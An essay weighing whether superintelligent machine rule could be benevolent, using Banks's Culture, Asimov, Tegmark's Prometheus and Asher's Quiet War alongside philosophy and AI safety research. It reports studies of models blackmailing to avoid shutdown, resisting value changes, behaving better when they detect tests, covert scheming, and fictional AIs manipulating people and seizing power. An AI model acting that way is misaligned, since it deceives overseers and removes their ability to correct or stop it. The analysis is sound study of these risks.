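A machine able to think about anything could think about its own goals, but it would have to judge them by a standard it already had. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would see that stopping leads to fewer paperclips, and so would carry on. People sometimes give up a goal after reflection, largely because it conflicts with other values they hold. A machine trained on human writing may have picked up some of these values too, in which case reflection could improve its goals. This is a reason for hope about machines that already resemble us, but not about intelligent machines in general.

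### Whose side morality is on

A machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might still not rule as people would like. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian ought to give it everything. A superintelligence might be such a being, or could build some. An impartial ruler might also side with animals. People kill more than eighty billion land animals a year for food, and the ruler could ban meat well before it addressed people's own priorities. Many would call that moral progress, even if it made people feel less free.

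Özkural, though generally an optimist, runs into a similar difficulty. He considers several goals that any civilised being might accept, such as preserving life and culture or maximising the number of free minds, and finds that even seemingly benevolent goals can carry significant risk.

He also complains that the case for AI catastrophe depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. The case for automatic benevolence is open to the same complaint. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at

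0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

The other 59% wouldn't all be disaster, since a machine's makers could have made it good. But the machine's intelligence wouldn't guarantee that they had succeeded.

### Would a clever machine get bored?

Banks's boredom argument avoids moral truth altogether, and it needs only a mind that likes finding things out. Whether it works depends on what the mind values. Take a machine that scores possible universes by

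score = *a* × number of copies + *b* × variety.

If *b* is large, the machine behaves as Banks expects and soon tires of copying itself. If *b* is zero, the trillionth copy is worth as much as the first, so the machine never tires. Greater intelligence would raise the machine's score without changing either number. Banks's designers give the Minds a desire to understand, so *b* is large for them. He then assumes that any "self-respecting" AI would have the same desire, which is what he needed to show.

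Every intelligent agent needs some curiosity, because it can't achieve much in a world it doesn't understand. But curiosity of that kind is a means to an end. A machine that makes copies of itself would study physics only as long as this helped it make more copies.

A machine with a taste for novelty might not favour people either. Fetlińska describes how the Minds in *Excession* spend their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws, an activity they call Infinite Fun. One drone in the novel says it could never stand humans, whom it calls "squidgy great slow lumps". The Minds must have some reason other than curiosity to run trains and answer questions on an Orbital.

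### Musk's curious machine

Elon Musk has made a similar argument part of the purpose of his AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported his claim that the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He explained his reasoning in a 2026 interview with John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in Patel's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Musk argued that a mind must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so a mind with that goal would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also wonder what will become of humanity, so it would want humanity to continue. He said Mars is boring compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks. He also said Banks's Culture novels are probably the closest thing to a future that isn't dystopian.

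Patel replied that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that an AI would gain very little by removing humanity, perhaps a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would lose all the information that people provide. His point about how little the AI would gain is stronger than it may sound. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to the whole solar system could leave us the entire planet and give up very little.

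An AI still limited to Earth would be in a different position, because people would be using most of the land, power and factories within its reach. An AI that sees no benefit in leaving resources to people also has no reason to leave them even a small amount. Musk thinks the benefit is information, but an AI could get much of that from records and a few thousand people.

A ruler can be curious about people without being kind to them, as some of the fictional rulers show. Colossus experimented on people to learn about their emotions, and the ship in "The State of the Art" kept the Earth as a control group. Musk compares humanity's future to that of chimpanzees, for whom people have set aside protected areas. But chimpanzees are endangered, and curious scientists in American laboratories spent decades infecting them with hepatitis to learn about the disease. The protected areas exist mainly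 because other people cared what happened to the animals.

Truth-seeking has a related problem. In the version of the conversation on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Patel points out that Soviet and Nazi scientists made real discoveries, so a mind can be rigorous about physics and still serve a terrible cause. Musk replies that a scientist stuck in such a system needn't believe in it, citing Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer, who got into trouble with the Nazis for preferring the Moon to weapons. But von Braun seems to be a better example for Patel, because after the Gestapo arrested him in 1944, he went back to work on the V-2, a missile that slave labourers built and that killed thousands of people.

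Musk repeated the argument in October 2026 to his biographer Walter Isaacson. In an edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that a curious system would naturally treat human civilisation as a valuable sample to study, and that people won't be able to give orders to something a million times cleverer than they are. He was less sure elsewhere in the interview, joking, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

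Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that these were only probabilities and that he wanted tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their source. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*, he also proposed that rival companies examine each other's models a week before release. Both precautions would be useful even if his argument about curiosity is wrong.

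### What current models show

Experiments on language models can show whether behaviour has improved as models have become more capable, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would do. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking many models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The more capable a model was, the better its choices fitted a single consistent ranking. More capable models also had rankings more like one another's.

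The models' agreement is what one would expect if intelligent minds converged on moral truths, but some of the values they converged on were ugly. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and more capable models were more opposed to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from similar data. Answers to such questions can also change with the wording, so they may be a poor guide to how a model would act.

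*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is better evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to those questions. A little extra training had made the model's values much worse while leaving it capable.

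The same experiment also gives the other side some support. The model's bad behaviour spread beyond code, which suggests that values come in clusters, and perhaps good ones do too. This is roughly what one would expect from Petersen's argument about coherence. The experiment also lends some support to Musk's narrower claim that forcing an AI to lie could make it do terrible things. He bases that claim on HAL 9000, who has to hide a mission's purpose from its crew, but the experiment is much better evidence than the film. When Betley and colleagues had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, so that no deception was involved, the effect disappeared.

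Models are also getting better at moral advice, which supports the second premise. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral and more thoughtful than the advice in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". People's approval doesn't prove that advice is morally right, but it is hard to think of a much better test.

Knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which the third premise rules out. The scenario left them few other ways to avoid being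 shut down, so the percentages don't predict everyday behaviour. Capability alone doesn't explain how often a model resorted to blackmail. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoner than GPT-4.1, did so in only 9% of runs, though in a version of the test that was modified because it had misunderstood the original.

Training can also greatly improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about written rules against scheming before it acted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model noticing more often that it was in a test, but either way its behaviour changed because people trained it to change.

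More capable models don't always pursue their aims more steadily, either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, splits a model's errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. It then measures

incoherence = variance ÷ total error.

Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This counts against the idea of a brilliant machine calmly pursuing the wrong goal, at least for now, but an erratic ruler can do as much damage as a determined one.

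In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope during internal tests. This is some evidence against the hope that models will stop exceeding their authority as they improve, although one model can't establish a trend and going beyond instructions isn't always wrong.

The best recent evidence for the hopeful view comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described it as the best-aligned model the company had released by nearly every measure it had. It was also the most capable. Anthropic had been working on both, so the two could improve together without one causing the other. The same document says that the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any the company had released, because people give a more capable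 model harder tasks and more freedom. Roughly,

expected harm = chance of misbehaving × damage done when it does.

If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but can do fifty times as much damage, the expected harm is five times greater. A machine that governed everyone could do more damage than any model in use today, so it would have to be far better behaved just to be equally safe.

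## How did the fictional rulers become trustworthy and gain power?

A machine fit to govern everyone would need good goals, and someone would have to confirm them before it took power. Most of the fictional rulers already hold power when their stories begin. The table compares what their authors say about how they reached that point.

| Ruler | How it came to have its goals | How it gained power | How anyone knew it was safe |
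|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | The manufacturer builds the First Law into every robot brain | Governments and companies come to rely on their advice | The manufacturer calls a fault impossible, though no human can check the design |
| The humanoids | Sledge writes the Prime Directive | They offer free service, and people sign over their property | Nobody did, and Sledge found his mistake after they had spread |
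| Colossus | Forbin's team builds it to prevent war | The President gives it the missiles, and it threatens to use them | Nobody did, and Forbin had misgivings |
| Prime Intellect | Lawrence gives it the Three Laws | It works out a new physics and can move matter at will | Lawrence liked the answers its predecessors gave |
| The Minds of the Culture | Other AIs design them, but Banks doesn't say who designed the earliest | Banks doesn't say | They have a record of thousands of years, but Banks describes no check at the start |
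| The Thunderhead | Shusterman never fully explains it | It does the work of governments better than they did | Readers see its private thoughts, but the characters can't |
| The Sibyl System | They come from the human minds inside it | The Japanese state adopts it | The state vouches for it and hides how it works |
| Helios | Two rival surveillance AIs merge into one | It already runs the world's communications and asks Denton for the rest | Denton has only its word |

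The eight works give the most detail on how their rulers gained power and the least on how anyone knew the rulers were safe. None describes a check that a dishonest machine would have failed.

### Habit, competence and emergency

Asimov's Machines gained their authority by habit. At the end of "Evidence", Susan Calvin recalls that Byerley became the first World Co-ordinator in 2044, when the regions of the Earth formed a federation, and adds that the Machines were running the world by then anyway. She doesn't mention anyone deciding that they should. People followed the Machines' advice because it was good. Following it once didn't commit them to following it for ever, but by 2052 the economy could no longer do without the Machines.

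The Thunderhead in *Scythe* earned its authority by governing well. Curie's journal dates its arrival to 2042, when computing power became practically unlimited and the cloud that stored everyone's files became something much greater. Its record is solid evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a machine that wanted power for its own ends would also govern well until nobody could take the power back. The founders of the scythedom seem to have understood this when they withheld the power to kill from the Thunderhead. In the other stories, people never withhold a power on the grounds that they can't check the machine.

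Sibyl came to power during a global collapse. The state presented it as an impartial computer and concealed the human brains inside it, so the public didn't know what it was accepting. An emergency makes such deception easier, because people who fear the alternative are less likely to insist on inspecting the system.

### The missing history of the Culture

In his essay on the Culture, Banks only outlines how it formed, because the full story is too complicated to tell there. He says its formation was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than its later manner suggests. Ships and habitats belonging to seven or eight humanoid species formed an alliance because they needed one another's support to break away from the states and companies they came from. He calls this the most vulnerable point in the Culture's history, where it is easiest to argue that things would have turned out differently.

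He expects the rebels to win eventually because of how space works. An army can surround a rebellious town, but a self-sufficient habitat is hard to besiege, and a state that blows one up loses whatever it hoped to get from it. Killing a hundred rebels also tends to produce two or three hundred more. Banks assumes that the old powers have won before, but they have to win every time, and the rebels need to win only once. If each rebellion had just a 5% chance, the chance that at least one in sixty would succeed is

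1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

This works as long as the losers survive to try again and the winners keep what they have won. Repeated attempts could also favour a bad machine ruler. If sixty projects each had a 5% chance of producing a machine that took power for bad ends, and nobody could remove it afterwards, humanity would have to avoid that outcome in all sixty.

Banks says less about the machines. The Culture developed AI at about the time it moved into space, and its humans and AIs at first cooperated to survive. Trust may have grown in those years, when a ship's crew and its computer would have died without each other. But a machine's behaviour while it needs people is a poor guide to its behaviour once it doesn't, and the Minds stopped needing people long ago.

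In 2010, Roberts asked Banks how much conflict there was in the Culture's past. Banks replied that there was probably a lot but "I've never worked it out". He had left the period open in case he wanted to set a story there, though he suspected that only the mature Culture, from the Idiran war onwards, really interested him.

*The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), the last of the novels, gives some details of the Culture's founding. According to *Banks in His Element* (Raets, 2012), a people called the Gzilt took part in the negotiations that created the Culture and withdrew at the last moment. The publisher, Little, Brown, places this ten thousand years before the main story. According to Wikipedia's *The Culture*, the novel also names one of the civilisations that did join, the Buhdren Federality, and the founders included "machine sentiences" as well as humanoids. If so, the first machines helped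 to write the Culture's founding terms, and nobody appointed them to govern.

The one Culture novel that goes back to the founding doesn't explain how the negotiators satisfied themselves that the AIs were safe. Its plot is about the Gzilt's holy book, which made them feel chosen because its predictions about science kept coming true. A man who was alive at the founding knows that another species planted the book as an experiment. A group of Minds confirms this but decides not to tell the Gzilt, who are about to leave the material universe for good. The Minds' reasons are kind, since the truth could spoil a decision the Gzilt have already made, but they still keep the Gzilt from learning the truth about their own origins.

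The Gzilt, by contrast, run their warships on speeded-up copies of the crews' minds, so the builders started with minds whose characters they already knew. This doesn't guarantee safety, because people change when they gain power, and a copy might too.

### Four problems a story can skip

An author who begins a story after the transition to machine rule can skip four problems. People have to work out what goals a good ruler should have. They have to give the machine those goals, which takes a different skill. Even a perfect account of justice is useless if the machine ends up pursuing something else. They have to verify that the machine has the intended goals. And they have to get through a period when rival companies and states are building their own machines.

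Asimov, Williamson and Roger Williams concentrated on choosing the goals. Their machines follow the Three Laws or the Prime Directive faithfully, and the trouble comes from what those rules leave out or how the machines extend them. The stories therefore make installing rules look much easier than choosing them. Real developers train a language model until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing laws into it. The model can pick up tendencies that nobody intended, as Betley and colleagues found when they trained one on insecure code. *Psycho-Pass* avoids the installation problem by using human brains, which already have goals, but Japan then has to live with those goals.

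Most of these stories leave out rivalry between machines. Shusterman mentions no competing cloud that might have become a second Thunderhead. Asimov has four Machines in four regions, but they cooperate. Jones gives Colossus a Soviet rival, then has the two machines join forces.

Rivalry matters because a builder can solve the other three problems and still lose. Imagine five projects, each with a 90% chance of producing a safe machine, in a world where a single unsafe one could cause a catastrophe. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five machines are safe is

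0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

A sixth careful project would lower that figure, unless its machine could protect everyone from the other five. Competition is also likely to make each project less safe, because a company that spends an extra year on testing may not launch first.

### What passing a test proves

Verification is easier to think about with numbers. Say the builders consider a new machine equally likely to be good or deceptive, where a deceptive machine wants power for itself and behaves well until it has it. A good machine passes their tests. If every deceptive machine passes too, a pass tells them nothing, and the odds stay even. If the tests catch 90% of deceptive machines, then after a pass

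P(good) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

That would still leave a 9% chance of handing the world to a deceptive machine, so the builders would want more tests. Three tests, each as good as the first, would miss only one deceptive machine in a thousand and raise the chance that the machine was good to 99.9%, but only if the tests were independent. A deceptive machine that always recognises a test will pass every one. If it recognises the first test half the time, and always passes when it does, the test catches only 45% of such machines, and a pass raises the chance that the machine is good to about 65%.

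Research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is becoming a practical difficulty. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that the best models of the time could tell tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report warned that models were doing this more often.

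A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect its behaviour. In research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, models tended to act covertly less often when they reasoned that they might be in a test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals of this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse. These results don't prove that models are concealing a plan, but they suggest that tests can overestimate how well models behave in ordinary use. Developers are trying to make tests look more like ordinary use and to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

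Honest machines can also pass tests they should fail. The humanoids would have truthfully told any inspector that they meant to guard people from harm. Lawrence heard a computer explain sensibly whom it would save from drowning, but nobody asked what it would do if it could prevent every death on Earth. A test of a future ruler has to include the situations it will face as a ruler, and those are hard to stage without giving it the power to rule.

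### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the period the novels skip, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. Colleagues at a technology company consider the Omega Team dreamers and don't know how close the team is to success. The team has built an AI called Prometheus that is mainly good at designing better AIs. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version far exceeds their targets. That night they start using it to do small online jobs, such as transcribing recordings, and they are soon making a million dollars a day.

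The Omegas' chief executive chose them for their idealism as well as their talent, and they are convinced that someone less idealistic will build such a machine if they don't. They also expect governments to steal their code, or even kidnap them, if the secret gets out, so they work in secret and try to finish before anyone else knows there is a race.

The Omegas can't verify Prometheus's goals because they don't know how those goals will change as it improves itself, so they confine it. The main system has no internet connection, and the programs it writes for customers run inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out, and then the Omegas wipe the box's memory. They give up the video-game market, worth billions, because a game needs full access to the player's computer. Films seem safer because a film can't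 escape and copy itself.

Prometheus can still influence people through its films. By the end of the first film, some of the Omegas are in tears and have forgotten who made it. Later in the book, Tegmark imagines Prometheus escaping by impersonating a guard's dead wife. In the main story it doesn't need to escape, because it already plans the Omegas' business empire, designs their data centres, and recommends whom to bribe. People still handle every order, but they become less and less able to judge the orders. A deceptive Prometheus could have written much the same plan as a loyal one, at least until the last step.

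The takeover itself is peaceful. Omega companies hire many of the workers they have displaced, and their free news channels win the trust of every political faction. After about two years, the channels begin to persuade. They calm old conflicts and promote seven slogans, among them democracy, free trade and tax cuts, whose hidden purpose is to weaken every existing source of power. Candidates picked by Prometheus win landslides, and a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance gradually becomes a world government. Popularity turns out to be cheap. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity received about 4% of the world's income, so doubling the income of half the voters on Earth would cost

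4% of world income,

which a company that owned most of the new economy could easily afford.

The voters do live better, and they say so in polls, but they don't know whom they have elected. Nobody outside the team has tested the Omegas, and their good behavior while they were gaining trust doesn't show that they are idealists, because people posing as idealists would have behaved the same way. The same is true of an untested machine. Tegmark ends the story when a single group controls the planet, and asks what its plan was. He describes the rise to power that Banks left out, but doesn't say what a good ruler should want.

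### The Quiet War

In the Polity novels of the British writer Neal Asher, the AIs take power themselves. *The Ever Expanding Polity* (2020), his short history of the setting, starts with states and corporations spreading through the solar system and using AI against each other for gain. A scientist links his mind to a computer and invents faster-than-light travel, but dies as a result, and many groups leave to found colonies. Soon afterwards the AIs "decide enough is enough" and seize control in a nearly bloodless coup, later called the Quiet War. An AI named Earth Central has ruled ever since.

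The novel *Brass Man* (2005) makes the takeover sound more gradual. The AIs slowly gain political and military power, and the public, which has always despised its leaders, notices that the machines are better at everything. People are also too comfortable to be easily stirred into revolution. Both versions may be accurate, since a coup meets little resistance when the people it overthrows have already stopped governing.

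In Asher's account of the rivalry, the AIs belonged to competing owners but still acted together, which means the owners had completely lost control of them. This turned out well only because the AIs happened to want a decent society, and the short history doesn't explain why they did. Asher says he wanted a future in which he could tell any story, and that it grew without much of a plan, so he may never have needed a reason.

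He portrays his machines less favorably afterwards. During a war with the prador, a species of giant hostile arthropods, an AI called Penny Royal goes insane after receiving orders that no soldier should have to obey. Some discarded war machines come to despise humanity, and human Separatists turn to terrorism to escape the AIs' rule. The prador lose the war because they won't use AI, which suggests that a society that refuses machine rule may have to defend itself against one that accepted it.

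### Losing influence without a seizure

Asher's AIs decide to take power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any person or machine setting out to take it.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and shop, but perhaps more because economies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About 60% of American national income pays for labour. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to their citizens less. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't, and a cautious state will fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to hand control to AI.

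Prosperity could hide the change. If an economy grew by 10% a year and people's own incomes by 3%, then after thirty years people would be about 2.4 times richer. If they had started with all of the economy's income, their share would have fallen to

(1.03 ÷ 1.10)^30 ≈ 14%.

People would feel better off each year while companies had less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford to live.

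The obvious remedies can backfire. If a government taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost a job, its citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't be enough either, because an obedient AI would help its company win the same competition.

The resulting state might look "even benevolent", with less crime and better services, while elections decided very little. Byerley's world in "The Evitable Conflict" fits this description quite well. A person there couldn't easily tell whether a kind ruler was looking after them or whether a system with no reason to look after them just hadn't stopped doing so yet. But Calvin can ask whether the purposes of Asimov's Machines are good, whereas in the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no ruler with purposes to ask about.

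The paper's case rests on incentives and historical parallels, because nobody has observed an economy that runs without people. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and politicians still fear them, though they live in states that need their children's work. The paper's most doubtful assumption is probably that people with honest and very capable AI advisers would fail to notice what was happening or to agree on a response. The paper itself recommends AI delegates to argue for ordinary people's interests, but companies and governments would have advisers too, and could probably afford better ones.

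### Starting after the hard part

Banks could fairly reply that he never meant to write instructions. In his interview with Roberts, he distinguished a practical utopia, which does the best it can for everyone with what it has, from an idealistic one, which has left scarcity behind. He thought that human beings as they are could probably not manage even the practical kind. The Culture is the idealistic kind, and Banks uses the novels to explore whether such a life would be worth having. For that purpose, an author may assume that a society got there without explaining how, just as a philosopher may assume that a machine rules well.

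The defence fails when someone uses the story to decide whether to set out. That decision depends on

P(success) × value of success + P(failure) × value of failure.

The Culture novels show how good success would be. A reader can reasonably come away wanting the Minds very much, but the novels contain almost nothing about how likely an attempt is to succeed or how bad a failure would be. Tegmark's and Asher's stories don't include estimates of either, but they do describe steps at which an attempt could go wrong.

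The defence also requires the resulting society to be the same however it came about. The Culture's founders might have inspected the first Minds for centuries and given them power gradually, or the Minds might have rigged the negotiations and hidden the evidence. People would have the same long lives and parties either way, so a reader who cares only about those needs no history. But the Minds' claim to be in charge would be very different in each case, and Banks never chose between the two beginnings.

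## What can be wrong with machine rule that works well?

If the Culture's founders did inspect the first Minds for centuries, find them kind and give them power gradually, most objections to the other fictional rulers would not apply to the Minds. Colossus bombs cities and the humanoids operate on people who complain, but a competent and kind ruler would do neither. Some philosophers think a serious objection would remain, and whether they are right matters well before anyone builds such a machine. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares building one to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the best outcome is a safe landing. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, nobody sensible would board, however low the risk of a crash.

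### The kind master

A slave whose master is kind, busy and rarely at home might never be given an order, so he gets up when he likes and works at what he likes. On a common modern view of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, he is free in practice because nobody stops him from doing what he wants. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an older republican tradition, thinks he isn't free at all, because the master could come home tomorrow in a bad mood. Pettit's own example is a horse that still wears a bridle while its rider lets it wander wherever it likes.

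*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this idea to superintelligence. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax law interferes with nearly everyone, but in a working democracy it needn't dominate them, because they can challenge it in court and vote out the government that passed it.

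Kindness makes a master less likely to interfere with his slave. If there is only a one in a million chance that the master will ever give an order, the slave has almost nothing to fear. But the slave is still just as dominated, because that chance depends on the master's character and the slave has no way to keep it low.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks that people working to make AI friendly are trying to guarantee this outcome, and that we would still be pets if they succeeded. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, does not mind the idea. Luck quotes him as saying that we want to be "the family pet".

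Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be a dictator even if it interfered only for our benefit, as a benevolent dictator does. He gives more weight to the idea that an AI could ask people what they want and then find the best way to do it. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that a government has to justify what it does and stop if its citizens aren't convinced. Their last resort is to overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent ruler, so it would listen only for as long as it chose to, much as the Thunderhead keeps its promise about scythes.

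Sparrow says that even a machine guaranteed never to want to harm us would have us at its mercy, because it could harm us if it did want to. He thinks only a machine that was unable to want this would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one or that it would count as an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that most people are unable to form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

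If Sparrow's exception stands, his objection becomes a doubt about engineering. Pettit's test is harder to pass. He describes domination as interference that the person affected doesn't control, and people might have no control over a machine incapable of malice.

Pettit also proposes an everyday test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects us to fail it with a superintelligence and to start trying to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners. People in the Culture argue freely with their Minds, so this isn't inevitable, but arguing is easier for them because the Minds will never hold it against them.

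### God, parents and bosses

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much. An all-powerful, perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could remove him from power, so anyone persuaded by Sparrow ought to hope that God doesn't exist. Some atheists, such as Christopher Hitchens, who compared heaven to North Korea, do hope so. But many people who value freedom would be delighted to learn that a perfectly good God was in charge. Luck suggests that they should give up the premise that we ought to want complete freedom.

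Luck imagines a future in which humanity has become decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that can't act against human interests would let the massacre go ahead, while one that can would stop us. The second future is plainly better, so Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as we can have while a good agent keeps the power to step in when that is right. He compares this to childhood, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children to some extent because removing that power altogether would deprive children of care and intimacy. Luck concedes that adults aren't children, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

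His example does show that a power to prevent atrocities can be worth some loss of freedom, but it is a much weaker argument for a machine that also runs the courts and the schools. Even Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state he recommends, though he may have meant mainly that humans find this hard.

I find a different reply to Sparrow harder to dismiss, though he half makes it himself. 

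Few people have the freedom Pettit describes even now. Sparrow says his point will be familiar to many women and employees, who know what it is like when somebody can make trouble for them at will. A machine that gave everyone a home and an income would let a wife leave a violent husband and a worker leave a bullying manager. A woman who now answers to a husband, a boss, a landlord and a secret police force would answer only to the machine. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so even by his measure she might be freer.

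Someone who traded a human government for a good machine ruler would lose the chance of a better government later. People have abolished slavery, won votes for women and brought down many secret police forces, and they could do so because their rulers were only human. The trade therefore looks much better to someone with a brutal government than to someone whose government already answers to its voters, and neither could reverse it.

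### Good results without reasons

A ruler can also wrong people by how it reaches its decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to organise information and steer decisions. He has in mind ordinary tools, such as software that picks out likely tax cheats, accumulating until nobody can follow how the state works, rather than a machine seizing power.

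Danaher asks whether such a state would be legitimate, meaning that it had the right to force its decisions on people. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Some philosophers consider only results, but he objects that this could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. Others consider only procedure, which could justify a respectful process that reliably led to disaster.

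He adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. If there are better and worse political outcomes, and some people are better at recognising them, then judging by results seems to favour giving those people power. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a government owes its citizens reasons they can understand and could reasonably accept. Danaher makes the same objection to algorithms:

1. Legitimate decisions require that people can take part in them and understand them.
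2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. The system wastes less room than a human one, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything unless the computer plans their route. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to question the factors a system uses to find likely tax cheats, not just be assured that it finds them, though they don't need to understand every line of code.

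Danaher acknowledges that algorithms could help understaffed tax offices raise money for public services, and that in some fields they predict better than experts. They may also be less biased. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may dislike automated profiling because they can count on human officers to favour them. Danaher notes that programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks any loss of understanding has to be weighed against gains like these.

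A superintelligent ruler might do better than Danaher's algorithms because it could explain its decisions to every citizen, at the right level and as often as they liked. But citizens could understand an explanation without being able to check it. Hardly anyone can personally check that a vaccine is safe, but rival laboratories can, and they would gain by exposing a mistake. Under a single machine ruler, the ruler might be the only one able to find its own mistakes.

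Consent could make up for some of this. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a chatbot called VIC, which Inoue says he built using a paid ChatGPT subscription. He lost, but if he had won, voters would have had a say beforehand and could have removed him and VIC at the next election. A vote to install a superintelligence would bind everyone who voted against it and everyone born afterwards, with no later election to reverse it. Nobody alive voted for most existing constitutions either, but people can usually amend them.

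### Aslan and the Minds

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's people have nothing important to do. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children join the war against a witch, but Aslan has already mustered the army, and he defeats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the children contribute little and that the plot would make more sense without the lion. He asks readers to imagine having the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to displace them as main characters. Anyone who would prefer that has accepted that the Minds are a drawback, though perhaps one worth tolerating.

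He accepts minds greater than ours, but he would like people to grow into Minds gradually. He wants the first superintelligence to have no inner experience, if possible, so that it wouldn't be a new and greater person. He also disputes Banks's claim that good works justify the Culture's easy life, arguing that the Minds could do that work faster on their own and that eventually there would be nobody left to rescue.

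One commenter on the post replied that people need something like the Minds to protect them from anyone who seeks glory through war. Another pointed out that if people could grow into Minds, somebody would rush ahead, and everyone else would have a new Aslan.

A third suggestion was that trade would keep people useful, since a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specialising. Another reader answered with an example. A Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a person can make one of either. If the Mind divides its year equally and the person makes a widget, they produce

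500 + 1 = 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets.

The person has added to production, but two Minds could have made 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. If the matter in a human body could be used to build a second Mind instead, trade gives nobody a reason to keep the human.

Yudkowsky's remark that "the humans need to be needed" is more convincing than his talk of main characters. Most people have never had a leading part in history, and few of them seem to mind. A nurse doesn't have to be the best in the world to find her work worthwhile, but she does need patients who would be worse off without her.

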